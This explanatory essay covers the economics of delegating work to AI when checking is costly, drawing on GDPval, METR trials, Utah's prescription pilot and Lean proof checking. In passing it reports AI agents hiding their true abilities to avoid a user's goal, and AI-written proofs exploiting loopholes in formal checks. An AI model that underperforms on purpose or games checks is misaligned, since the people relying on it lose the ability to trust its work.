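# Delegating work to AI when it is hard to check: verification costs and the risk of rare, severe failures

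## What do delegation, verification and rare-failure risk mean?

Delegating work to AI means giving an AI system a task that a person would otherwise do. Whether an organisation gains from this depends not only on the price and average quality of the output, but also on the time needed to check it and the losses caused by errors that go unnoticed. Checking time and losses both vary greatly from task to task.

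A mathematician might ask an AI system to prove a theorem in a form that a computer can check. A proof-checking program checks every step, so she mainly has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem she wanted. An undetected error would usually waste some work by other mathematicians who relied on the result.

When a company asks for a report on the market for a new product, the result is harder to check. Reading the report takes an hour, but checking it means tracing figures to their sources, repeating the estimates and perhaps phoning a few buyers. A thorough check can take nearly as much work as writing the report afresh. Market research done by people already has this problem. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Give No Credence to Lemons! Some Lessons in Market Research* warned utility managers and regulators that faulty work easily goes undetected, since telling market information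 from noise takes institutional knowledge and technical skill. A missed error may do no harm if nobody acts on the figure, but it may also lead the company to build a factory for demand that does not exist.

The last example is renewing a prescription, which the health technology company Doctronic has been automating in Utah since January 2026 under a state pilot. People disagree about what checking a renewal should involve. Confirming that the patient holds a valid prescription takes a query to a national pharmacy database, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). It takes much more to confirm that the medicine still suits the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full medical record may include but a dispensing record does not reliably include: kidney and liver tests, blood pressure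 trends, new diagnoses, a recent pregnancy and hospital discharge notes. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) told the state that every refill requires a reassessment, without which patients may stay on outdated therapy for months or years. The office acknowledged the full record's value but pointed out that ordinary clinics often work through renewals in a queue, with a covering clinician giving each one limited attention.

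Most wrong renewals would probably do little harm, but a few could be disastrous. The Office wanted patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban to answer questions about signs of bleeding, including bleeding inside the skull, before each refill. It also wanted the heart-rhythm drug flecainide removed from the list. The patient pays $4 per renewal (Medical Economics, 2026), so one bad outcome could cost many thousands of times the fee.

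### Terms and notation

*Delegation* is giving a task to an AI system, with or without a person checking the result. *Verification* is finding out whether work is right and fit for use. A person, a program or another AI system may do it. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an AI output or action before it takes effect. According to the Utah Department of Commerce (2026), the Utah pilot began this way, with a licensed physician approving every AI renewal before it went to a pharmacy. *Unchecked delegation* means letting AI output take effect without review of each case. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it and verify the output, or delegate it without checking.

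Six quantities describe the choice.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the market report |
|---|---|---|
| H | Cost of a person doing the task | An analyst's pay for the research and writing |
| R | Cost of reviewing one AI output | Pay for the hours spent tracing figures and repeating estimates |
| w | Share of AI outputs that a reviewer accepts | Usable reports as a share of all the reports drafted |
| p | Probability of an AI error | Chance that a report contains a wrong figure that matters |
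| q | Probability that review catches an error that is present | Chance that the reviewer notices the wrong figure |
| L | Loss from an error that gets through | Money lost on a launch that the wrong figure encouraged |

If an AI's work on a task fails with probability p, and each failure loses the organisation L, the expected loss per task without review is p × L. A review that costs R and catches a failure with probability q reduces that expected loss to p × (1 − q) × L.

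The acceptance rate w does not measure correctness, because a reviewer may reject an accurate report that answers the wrong question and may accept a report that is wrong. If reviewers reject only the outputs in which they find an error, then w = 1 − pq, where p is the share of outputs that contain an error and q is the share of those that reviewers catch. For example, if one output in ten contains an error and reviewers catch four in five of these, they accept 92% of outputs, and 2% of all outputs go into use with an error.

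R and q are also linked, because a longer review catches more errors. In the model by Huang and colleagues, the worker chooses a level of verification effort s, and the probability of detecting an error rises with s, but by less with each added unit of effort. One form they use is 1 − e^(−αs), where α is the worker's skill at catching AI errors. When αs equals 1, the worker catches 63% of errors; twice that effort catches 86%, and three times catches 95%. A detection rate therefore means little unless the review time is also given. The physician who clears a queue of refills has a low R and, quite possibly, a low q, though the Utah officials conceded that there is little good national data on how thorough such reviews are.

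### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists studied the problem of judging quality long before AI. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can inspect before buying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, such as repairs, whose quality the buyer may never know for certain.

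The root of the trouble, according to Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, is that the customer does not know what he needs. After a repair he can tell whether the car runs. If it does, he still cannot tell whether a cheaper repair would have been enough, and he may not even know whether the mechanic replaced the part on the bill. (Hence the old advice to ask for the broken part back.)

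A computer-checkable proof is close to a search good, since the user can run the checker before relying on the result. The market report mixes all three types. Its citations are a search good, because a reader can inspect them in advance. Its forecast of next year's sales is an experience good, because the sales figures will eventually arrive. Its choice of market is a credence good, because the company never observes the launch it did not make and so cannot tell whether the report overlooked a better option. For the patient, a prescription renewal is entirely a credence good. The patient feels the same as before, though kidney function may be declining. If harm does follow months later, it may be hard to trace to the renewal.

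The words "for the patient" are needed there because the class of a good depends on who is judging it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This is consistent with expertise protecting the buyer, but unnecessary surgery need not explain the whole gap, because doctors' families may also differ from other people in health and habits.

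Experts also need relevant information. A physician who has last month's blood tests can judge a prescription renewal that the patient cannot, but without the tests, the physician's training helps much less. Automated safeguards have the same limit. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found nothing in the public materials on the Utah pilot to show that the system had access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes their conclusion: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Here, "escalate" means to pass a case to a person.

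### Agents and audits

In economics, the principal is the party that hands over work and gains from the result, and the agent is the party that does the work. The principal-agent problem arises because the two want different things. An agent who makes the effort while someone else gets the reward tends to work less hard than on a project of their own, a tendency called moral hazard (*Teaming Up with AI*, 2026). *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) illustrates the problem with a gold mine. Digging hard costs the worker 10 and shirking costs nothing. The employer cannot watch the work and learns only whether the find is worth $2,000 or $500. A worker on a fixed wage gains nothing from effort and shirks, but a wage that rises with the value of the find makes effort worthwhile. The employer then gets good work without inspecting it, but only because both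 sides can see what the find is worth. Performance pay helps much less when the product is a credence good and the principal cannot observe the outcome either.

In costly state verification, one party observes an outcome for free and the other must pay to observe it. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out the best contract for such a case. An entrepreneur raises money for a project and alone learns what it earned, but an audit would reveal the earnings exactly, at a cost. The parties agree beforehand which results will lead to an audit and what the entrepreneur pays in each case. The payment must be the same for all unaudited results, since the entrepreneur would otherwise always claim the one with the smallest payment. For audited results, the payment plus the audit cost must be less than that fixed sum, or the entrepreneur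 would never ask for an audit. Townsend showed that under fairly general conditions the best contract of this kind requires an audit only for results below some threshold. Ordinary debt works this way, since the borrower pays a fixed amount and is audited only after a default. Insurance with a deductible is similar, since small losses lead to no claim and no inspection. Townsend also found that random audits can do better.

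### What changes when the agent is an AI system

Townsend's contract requires less checking because the informed party knows when the news is bad and has a reason to request an audit. Neither condition is assured with an AI system, which may produce a false sales figure with no sign of doubt and loses nothing by failing to flag it.

An AI system has no wage to lose or career to protect. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that contract terms work as an incentive only if the system's behaviour can respond to them, and proposes measuring that response, which other models assume. It also treats tenure, retained memory and reputation as ways to influence personal AI agents that serve the same user for weeks. Designers may therefore be able to build in something like a reputation, but it would be rash to rely on one now.

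*Teaming Up with AI* gives two reasons why an AI system may not do what its user wants: people cannot fully communicate their goals, and the system acquires goals from several sources, some of them contradictory. Some AI agents have hidden their true abilities to avoid pursuing a user's goal, which looks much like shirking from the outside. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), it is still disputed whether this should be called moral hazard.

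Ordinary incentives still apply to the people and firms around the system. The company that sells access to a model has revenue and a reputation to protect, and the employee who uses the model has a wage. However, *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) likens the trade in language-model services to a credence-goods market and notes that its many smaller providers have less reputation to lose. Older economic models of auditing put the principal in charge of inspection, but Huang and colleagues let the employee decide how hard to check, while the employer judges only results. In their illustrative case, a failure means a loss of 6 units for the employee and 12 for the institution. An employee who weighs these losses rationally can then check less than the employer would want, so the moral hazard moves from doing the task to checking it.

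Output has also become very cheap. Huang and colleagues often set the AI system's cost of doing the task to zero for simplicity. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the cost of any work that people can measure to fall toward zero, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. They say this is why the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. Once the draft is nearly free, R makes up most of the total cost.

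Severe failures can also come from repetition, when one AI system makes the same mistake in many places. Suppose 1,000 clinics each see one patient with the same unusual combination of two medicines, and each clinic's doctor has a 1% chance of misjudging it, independently of the others. About ten patients get the wrong prescription. Now suppose all the clinics use one AI system, which has a 1% chance of having learned the wrong rule for that combination. The expected number of errors is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of a thousand. An organisation or insurer that could absorb ten errors a year may not survive a thousand at once.

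### Expensive checks and rare failures

The complaint that AI is "hard to trust" often covers two different obstacles to delegation. The first is that checking is expensive. In the market report example, a company that pays for a thorough review will find most of the errors, but R may use up whatever it saved by not paying H. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for work that is cheap to automate but unaffordable to verify, because competition pushes firms to deploy it unverified.

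The other obstacle can arise even when checking is easy. Imagine an AI agent that tidies a company's customer database every night. A reviewer can see at a glance whether its planned changes would delete something it should keep, so R is tiny and q is high. But the agent makes a ruinous plan perhaps once in ten thousand nights, or perhaps once in a million. This is a *severe failure*, an error whose loss is very large compared with the value of doing the task once. If the loss is $1 million, the higher failure rate adds $100 to the expected cost of each unchecked run and the lower rate adds $1. A thousand clean runs barely help to tell the two rates apart, since the chance of seeing them is about 90% at the higher rate and 99.9% at the lower. The company has to decide whether to keep doing a check that has never caught anything. *Rare-failure risk* is the expected loss from severe failures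 that happen too rarely to show up in ordinary use or testing.

*Reliability* is how consistently and predictably a system works and how limited its failures are. A high average success rate does not establish reliability, because two systems may both succeed 99% of the time while one fails by misspelling names and the other by wiping records.

Prescription renewal presents both obstacles. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but said that firm conclusions would need more time. A medical practitioner still had to authorise every request, so the safety record reflects the AI system and its reviewers together. The absence of reported incidents also does not establish that every patient was on the right dose, because checking that takes blood tests and a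 doctor's attention.

The two cases also need different remedies. Software that traces every figure in a market report to its source would lower R and might make delegation worthwhile immediately. To learn more about how often the database agent fails, the company needs far more runs, because glancing at the agent's plans faster would add no new information about its failure rate. Alternatively, the company could make a nightly backup, which would make L small without changing p.

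## When does it pay to have AI do a task and a person check it?

A company that has AI draft its market reports pays for a review of every draft, and pays an analyst to write the report whenever the reviewer rejects the draft. Whether this is cheaper than having the analyst write every report depends on how long a review takes and how often the draft is usable. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated both for a wide range of office work.

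### The time formula

GDPval is a set of 1,320 work tasks that OpenAI assembled to test AI models. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, software developers and real estate agents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied a finished product for each. One task, described in a poster by Patwardhan and colleagues, is to write an illustrated manual for staff who take reservations at a private golf club in Hawaii. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the AI's work against the professional's, without labels to show which was which.

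An appendix to the paper works out what these comparisons mean for someone deciding whether to use the AI. A person needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks, which cost $361 at median US wages. An expert needed 109 minutes, or $86, to assess an AI's attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues then suppose that a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is not good enough. If M is the time the model takes, the expected time is:

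M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5, OpenAI's best model in the study, took about 4.5 minutes per task, and its work passed 39% of the time. Including 109 minutes to check the work and 404 minutes to redo it by hand when it fails, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. If nobody checked the output, using GPT-5 would be 90 times as fast as working by hand.

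The professional can also ask the model for another attempt instead of taking over. If every attempt has the same chance w of being good enough, the professional needs 1/w attempts on average, and the expected time is (M + R)/w. For GPT-5 that is 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working by hand.

The table shows each model's speed relative to a person working alone, so a figure below 1 means that using the AI slowed the work.

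| Model | Share accepted (w) | Nobody checks | One try, with review | Repeated tries, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The fastest model in the table, GPT-4o, is the one that wasted the professional's time.

### The break-even acceptance rate

M is small enough here to ignore, so delegation saves time if R + (1 − w)H is less than H, or equivalently if w is greater than R/H. With GDPval's averages, R/H is 109/404, or 27%. The threshold for saving money is slightly lower, at 24%. The results for o4-mini fit this well, since its w of 29.1% was just above the threshold and it saved almost nothing.

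GPT-4o was far below the break-even point. Each review of its work took 109 minutes but saved an average of only 50, since one attempt in eight spared the professional a 404-minute task. Repeated tries made matters worse for GPT-4o but better for GPT-5, because a second attempt is worth reviewing only if the first one was.

Review also limits the possible speedup. Even if the model took no time and the professional accepted every output, the professional would still spend 109 minutes on review, so the work could go at most 3.7 times as fast.

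Even if a model succeeds on 39% of tasks on average, delegating some of them can lose time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), GPT-5 won only 22% of the time when the product was plain text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% on plain text but 46% on PDF files. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that win rates fell as tasks got longer. Such differences make the figures for repeated tries look too good. Suppose a model has a 78% chance of success on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 39%, but the professional could keep asking for new attempts on the second half and never get a successful one.

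### The same sum with newer models

These acceptance rates are all from 2025 and are badly out of date. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 beat or tied with professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. If H and R are unchanged, one try with review now takes 170 minutes (109 + 0.151 × 404), which is 2.4 times as fast as working by hand. Repeated tries would be 3.1 times as fast.

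Review accounts for nearly two-thirds of those 170 minutes. A model whose work always passed review would raise the gain from 2.4 to 3.7 times, and halving the review time with the same model would raise it to 3.5 times. In 2025 a better model was the best way to save more time, but faster checking has since become about as valuable.

These figures leave out the model's running time, M, because they assume the professional does something else while the model runs. That time may no longer be trivial. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that the model was more than 11 times as fast as an expert, but a typical task could still take it half an hour.

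The estimated speedup also depends heavily on whether ties count as successes. GPT-5.2 won or tied in 70.9% of comparisons but clearly won in only 49.8%. Trying the model once and reviewing its output is 1.8 times as fast as working by hand if ties count, and 1.3 times as fast if they don't. Counting ties seems right if the aim is work as good as a professional's. Even that standard may be too strict for many offices, because other experts rated most of GPT-5's losing entries at least acceptable.

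The 84.9% is the latest published win rate against human experts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gives scores from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GDPval-AA ranks models against one another using Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. An Elo rating cannot stand in for w because it does not show how often a person would accept the work. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 254 points above GPT-5.5, so its acceptance rate is probably higher. The benchmark results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include no GDPval score.

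### What the averages leave out

Patwardhan and colleagues took the 109 minutes for R from the time experts spent grading a task for the first time. This may be too high, because the graders had to rank two or more pieces of work and explain their choices in detail, which an ordinary reviewer need not do. But it may also be too low, because they had a professional's version to compare with, and an error they missed would have no consequences for them or anyone else.

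The formula is unfair to AI in three ways, all of which the paper's method leaves room to correct.

Human work needs review too. If a colleague spends 109 minutes checking each piece of work a professional produces, including work redone after an AI draft is rejected, a task done without AI takes 513 minutes. Delegation then breaks even when 21% of AI drafts are accepted, rather than 27%, and the maximum speedup from delegation rises from 3.7 to 4.7 times.

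Reviewers also get faster with practice, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, and learn to write prompts that lead to better second attempts. A reviewer who cut R in half would need to accept only 13% of outputs to break even, which is roughly GPT-4o's rate. However, a quicker review may catch fewer errors, and a formula based only on time would include the time saved but not the errors missed.

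The third correction is probably the largest. A professional who rejects a draft seldom throws all of it away. If repairing GPT-4o's rejected drafts took half as long as starting again, using it would have made work 1.4 times as fast instead of slowing it down. In fact, with GDPval's averages, delegation can save time even if no draft is ever usable as it stands, provided that repairs take less than 73% of the time needed to do the task from scratch. Many of the faults look easy to spot and repair. In a later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 left out required content in 5.4% of all samples and broke the formatting in 5.1%, while factual errors figured in 2.2%. (These are the faults that graders mentioned, so errors that they missed are not in the count.)

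The break-even acceptance rate of 27% favours AI because it leaves out the time somebody at work would spend writing the instructions. GDPval supplies instructions that contain everything the model needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut these instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out the context. A professional who does the task alone already knows that context. If explaining the task to the AI takes an hour, the break-even acceptance rate rises to 42%.

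### A test on software developers

The formula implies that AI will slow people down if they already work quickly and can rarely use its output. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial on people who might fit that description, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers, with an average of five years' experience on the software projects they worked on, did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

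The 19% slowdown is close to the 15% that GDPval's arithmetic gives for GPT-4o. If checking and prompting took 27% of H, as review does in GDPval, a 19% slowdown would mean that the developers could use the AI's work only about 8% of the time. This estimate is rough, because the developers could use AI for part of a task or ignore it. Still, by this formula, AI is less likely to save experts time, because their H is low and R need not fall in proportion. If the average GDPval professional worked twice as fast but took as long to review, the break-even acceptance rate would double to 54%. The paper, as quoted in vale.rocks' *Micros* (2025), also notes that developers reported AI helped much less on issues where they were expert.

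The developers did not notice that they had slowed down. Before the trial they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. A manager who asks staff how much time AI saves them may therefore be told that it saves time when it actually slows them down. To measure the effect, the organisation would have to time the work with and without AI.

That has since become difficult. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the original trial (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

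METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. The higher estimates rely on assumptions chosen to favour AI.

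GDPval reports an 11% saving for GPT-5, a model from about the same time. This falls between METR's two estimates, but the intervals are so wide that it only weakly supports the formula.

Surveys give much larger numbers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. Value can differ from speed because AI may lead people to take on different work. There is also reason to doubt the size of the estimates, because METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between belief and measurement in the first trial, gave the lowest answers of any group.

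### Adding the cost of errors

So far we have assumed that the only loss from a bad output is the time needed to redo it. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields cost far more than the work itself. To include them, we need p, q and L.

Review cuts the expected loss per task by q × p × L, so it pays for itself when that exceeds R. At GDPval's review cost of $86, if the AI makes a severe error in 1% of tasks and reviewers catch 80% of these, review is worthwhile when a severe error costs more than $10,750. (If each error caught also means redoing the task for $361, the threshold is about $11,100.) If the AI makes severe errors a tenth as often, the threshold is ten times as high.

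Deciding whether to delegate at all means comparing AI with review to a person working alone, who might make the same error. Ignoring rework, AI with review costs $86 and a person working alone costs $361, so delegating saves $275. If a severe error costs $1 million, that saving is canceled if AI with review lets through one more severe error than the person would in about 3,600 tasks, a difference of 0.0275 percentage points. At GPT-5.5's acceptance rate, rework reduces the saving to about $220, and one extra failure in 4,500 tasks would cancel it. A firm that does 200 such tasks a year would see one extra failure about every two decades, and could hardly tell it from bad luck.

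The same calculation can favour AI. If AI with review let through severe errors 0.1 percentage points less often than the person, the difference would be worth $1,000 per task, so delegation would pay even if it saved no time.

To show how the choice changes with L, the table gives the expected cost per task for one set of made-up error rates. As before, the AI makes a severe error in 1% of tasks and review catches 80% of these errors, while a person working alone makes a severe error in 0.1% of tasks. The costs leave out rework and the AI's fee, which was under a dollar for GPT-5.

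| Loss from a severe error | Unchecked AI | AI with review | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | $88 | $362 |
| $50,000 | $500 | $186 | $411 |
| $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $2,086 | $1,361 |

Having AI do the task unchecked is cheapest when a severe error would cost up to $10,750. From there to $275,000, it is cheapest to have a person review the AI's work, and above $275,000 it is cheapest to have the person do the task. If the person made severe errors in more than 0.2% of tasks, AI with review would let through fewer severe errors than the person working alone, and no loss would be large enough to justify doing the work by hand.

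With $1 million at stake, though, few organisations would rely on one person's unchecked work. If a person does the task, adding a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lowers the expected cost from $1,361 to $647. If AI does the task, adding a second reviewer who catches 80% of the errors the first one missed lowers the expected cost from $2,086 to $572, the lowest of all. But errors that get past one reviewer are often hard to see. If the second reviewer caught only half of them, the expected cost would be $1,172, and it would be cheaper to have one person do the task and another check it.

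## What makes some work cheap to check and other work expensive?

The 109 minutes GDPval's experts spent on a review is an average across very different kinds of work. Anyone who knows the rules can quickly check a finished sudoku, however long it took to solve. But checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

### Five properties that lower the cost of review

Work is cheapest to check when people agree on what counts as correct. Anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can check whether a solution follows them, but two editors can disagree about whether an essay is good, and their employer then pays for the time they spend discussing it as well as reading it.

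It helps even more if a program can apply the standard. Checking ten drafts takes a person about ten times as long as checking one, but running a program nine more times usually takes very little time or money.

Work is also harder to check when its outcome takes longer to arrive. A weather forecaster learns by the next day whether it rained, but someone who proposes a new scientific hypothesis may wait years for the evidence.

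A fourth property is whether errors are local, meaning that a reviewer can find them by looking at one part of the work at a time. A reviewer can catch a misquotation in an essay just by comparing it with the original, but can't find a missing argument by looking at any single passage.

Finally, review costs more when only a few people can do it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an attempt at ten research-level mathematics problems in specialised fields, where correctness is hard to establish without an expert. R then includes the expert's pay and often a long wait.

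An organisation can change some of these properties in advance by writing an answer key or a set of automatic tests. Writing them takes the same time however often they are used, so the time per output falls with each reuse. Tests that take 200 hours to write add 12 minutes per output if the organisation uses them on 1,000 outputs, but the full 200 hours if it uses them only once.

### Does AI improve fastest where answers are easy to check?

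In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. His "verifier's law" also predicts that AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

The argument rests on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can run millions of attempts if the checker is a fast program, but not if each one takes a lawyer an hour to check. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese summary of the post, lists Wei's five conditions: there is an objectively right answer, a check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the score ranks answers instead of only passing or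 failing them.

These conditions overlap with what a reviewer wants, but checking an AI's work during training differs from checking it in use. *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes problems whose solutions anyone can check, such as coding tasks that come with tests, from problems that resemble others with known answers. A developer can train a model on old competition questions and compare its answers with the key, but a user with a new question has no key. Wei's law is therefore mainly about p, the chance of an AI error, and AI can become good at work that its users still find hard to check.

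GDPval suggests that AI has already improved at work that is hard to check. Its tasks are slow to review, yet the share of AI work that matched or beat a professional's more than doubled in less than a year. This doesn't refute Wei, since skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to others, and developers can pay experts to grade some of the training work. But the result makes it risky to assume that AI will stay poor at a task because checking it is hard.

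OpenAI's success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where models write proofs in ordinary language, may be a second counterexample. A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) inferred from what OpenAI had disclosed that it had used general training methods "without verifiable rewards". Because this is an outsider's inference, it is weaker evidence than GDPval.

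Some of Wei's easy checks are also less complete than they look. He points out that a team may need years to build an app like Instagram, while anyone can see within a few clicks whether it works. But a few clicks won't show whether a stranger can read private messages. To rule that out, a reviewer has to consider everything an attacker might try, which may be harder than building the app.

### Mathematics: what a proof checker confirms

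Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it, and no one can personally check every result they rely on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". One way around it is to write theorems and proofs as code in Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, and have a computer check them.

The process has three steps:

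1. An author states the theorem in code, normally with definitions from a shared library. The main library, mathlib, has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

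A proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof, so making a wrong argument persuasive doesn't help it pass. A sign error that a tired referee might miss will normally cause the kernel to reject the proof.

The Lean editor can show a theorem as proved even though an earlier result it depends on contains "sorry", the keyword that marks an unfinished step. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends further checks. One command lists every axiom behind a theorem, which exposes unfinished steps and any extra assumptions the author has added. Another tool runs the stored proofs through the kernel again to catch code that added a theorem without a proper check. For the strictest test, the user writes the statement independently, and a program called comparator builds the proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly that statement.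 The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones, because an AI system may exploit a loophole that an honest mathematician would not look for.

Even the strictest test relies on a bug-free kernel, and Lean has had at least one bug that affected the soundness of its proofs. It also relies on the user having written the right statement. The difference between what a formal check confirms and what the user wanted is the *specification gap*.

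Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The obvious two-line Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement, but its kernel would reject any attempted proof.

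A misstated theorem is more dangerous if it happens to be true. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls such a theorem "true and off target". For example, if someone accidentally restricted Fermat's Last Theorem to exponents divisible by 4, a case Fermat could prove, a proof of the restricted version would pass every check.

So a person still has to read the statement, and how much there is to read varies enormously. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a couple of lines, although the AI-written proof that Anthropic announced in September 2026 runs to 13 million lines, and checking that the code ran took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to the Xena Project post. By contrast, the statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, currently needs over 10,000 lines of new definitions. The classification of finite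 simple groups, which the company Axiom recently formalised, relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library, and the Xena Project post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalisations, carries a warning that people still need to verify whether its formal statements match the original papers.

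Writing a formal proof used to take so much work that few people could use this kind of check. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI produced the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Formal proofs can still be huge. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

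### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three the next day. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two took from that paper.

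About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. We would expect this if formal checking works, but the three papers shared one error and could easily have all been among the 55% without code by chance. The way the kernel works is a better reason for confidence in formal checking. Three withdrawals in a day also don't give an error rate for the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, because experts need much longer than a day to read that many papers.

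Lean code also doesn't guarantee that a paper's main result has been checked. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem, according to Xena Project. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline Lean theorem is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who sees "comes with Lean code" and skips the paper may be relying on an unchecked proof. The Xena Project author saw no reason to expect failures among the rest, but noted that nobody had yet run all the recommended checks on many of them.

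### Software: an old test suite for new code

Programmers check most software with tests rather than formal proofs. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If a program already has thorough tests, checking a rewrite takes much less work, because the new version is supposed to do exactly what the old one did.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually large example. Bun is a program that developers use to run JavaScript. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust prevents many such mistakes automatically. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to translate it into Rust. Using Anthropic's Claude, with one engineer supervising, he did it in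 11 days in May 2026 for about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. The Linux suite had about 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner first tried the method on three files, then had Claude translate all 1,448 while other copies of Claude reviewed the changes. After Claude fixed the new code's initial compiler errors, about 16,000 in all, each failing test pointed to something specific to repair, and in two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code after every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

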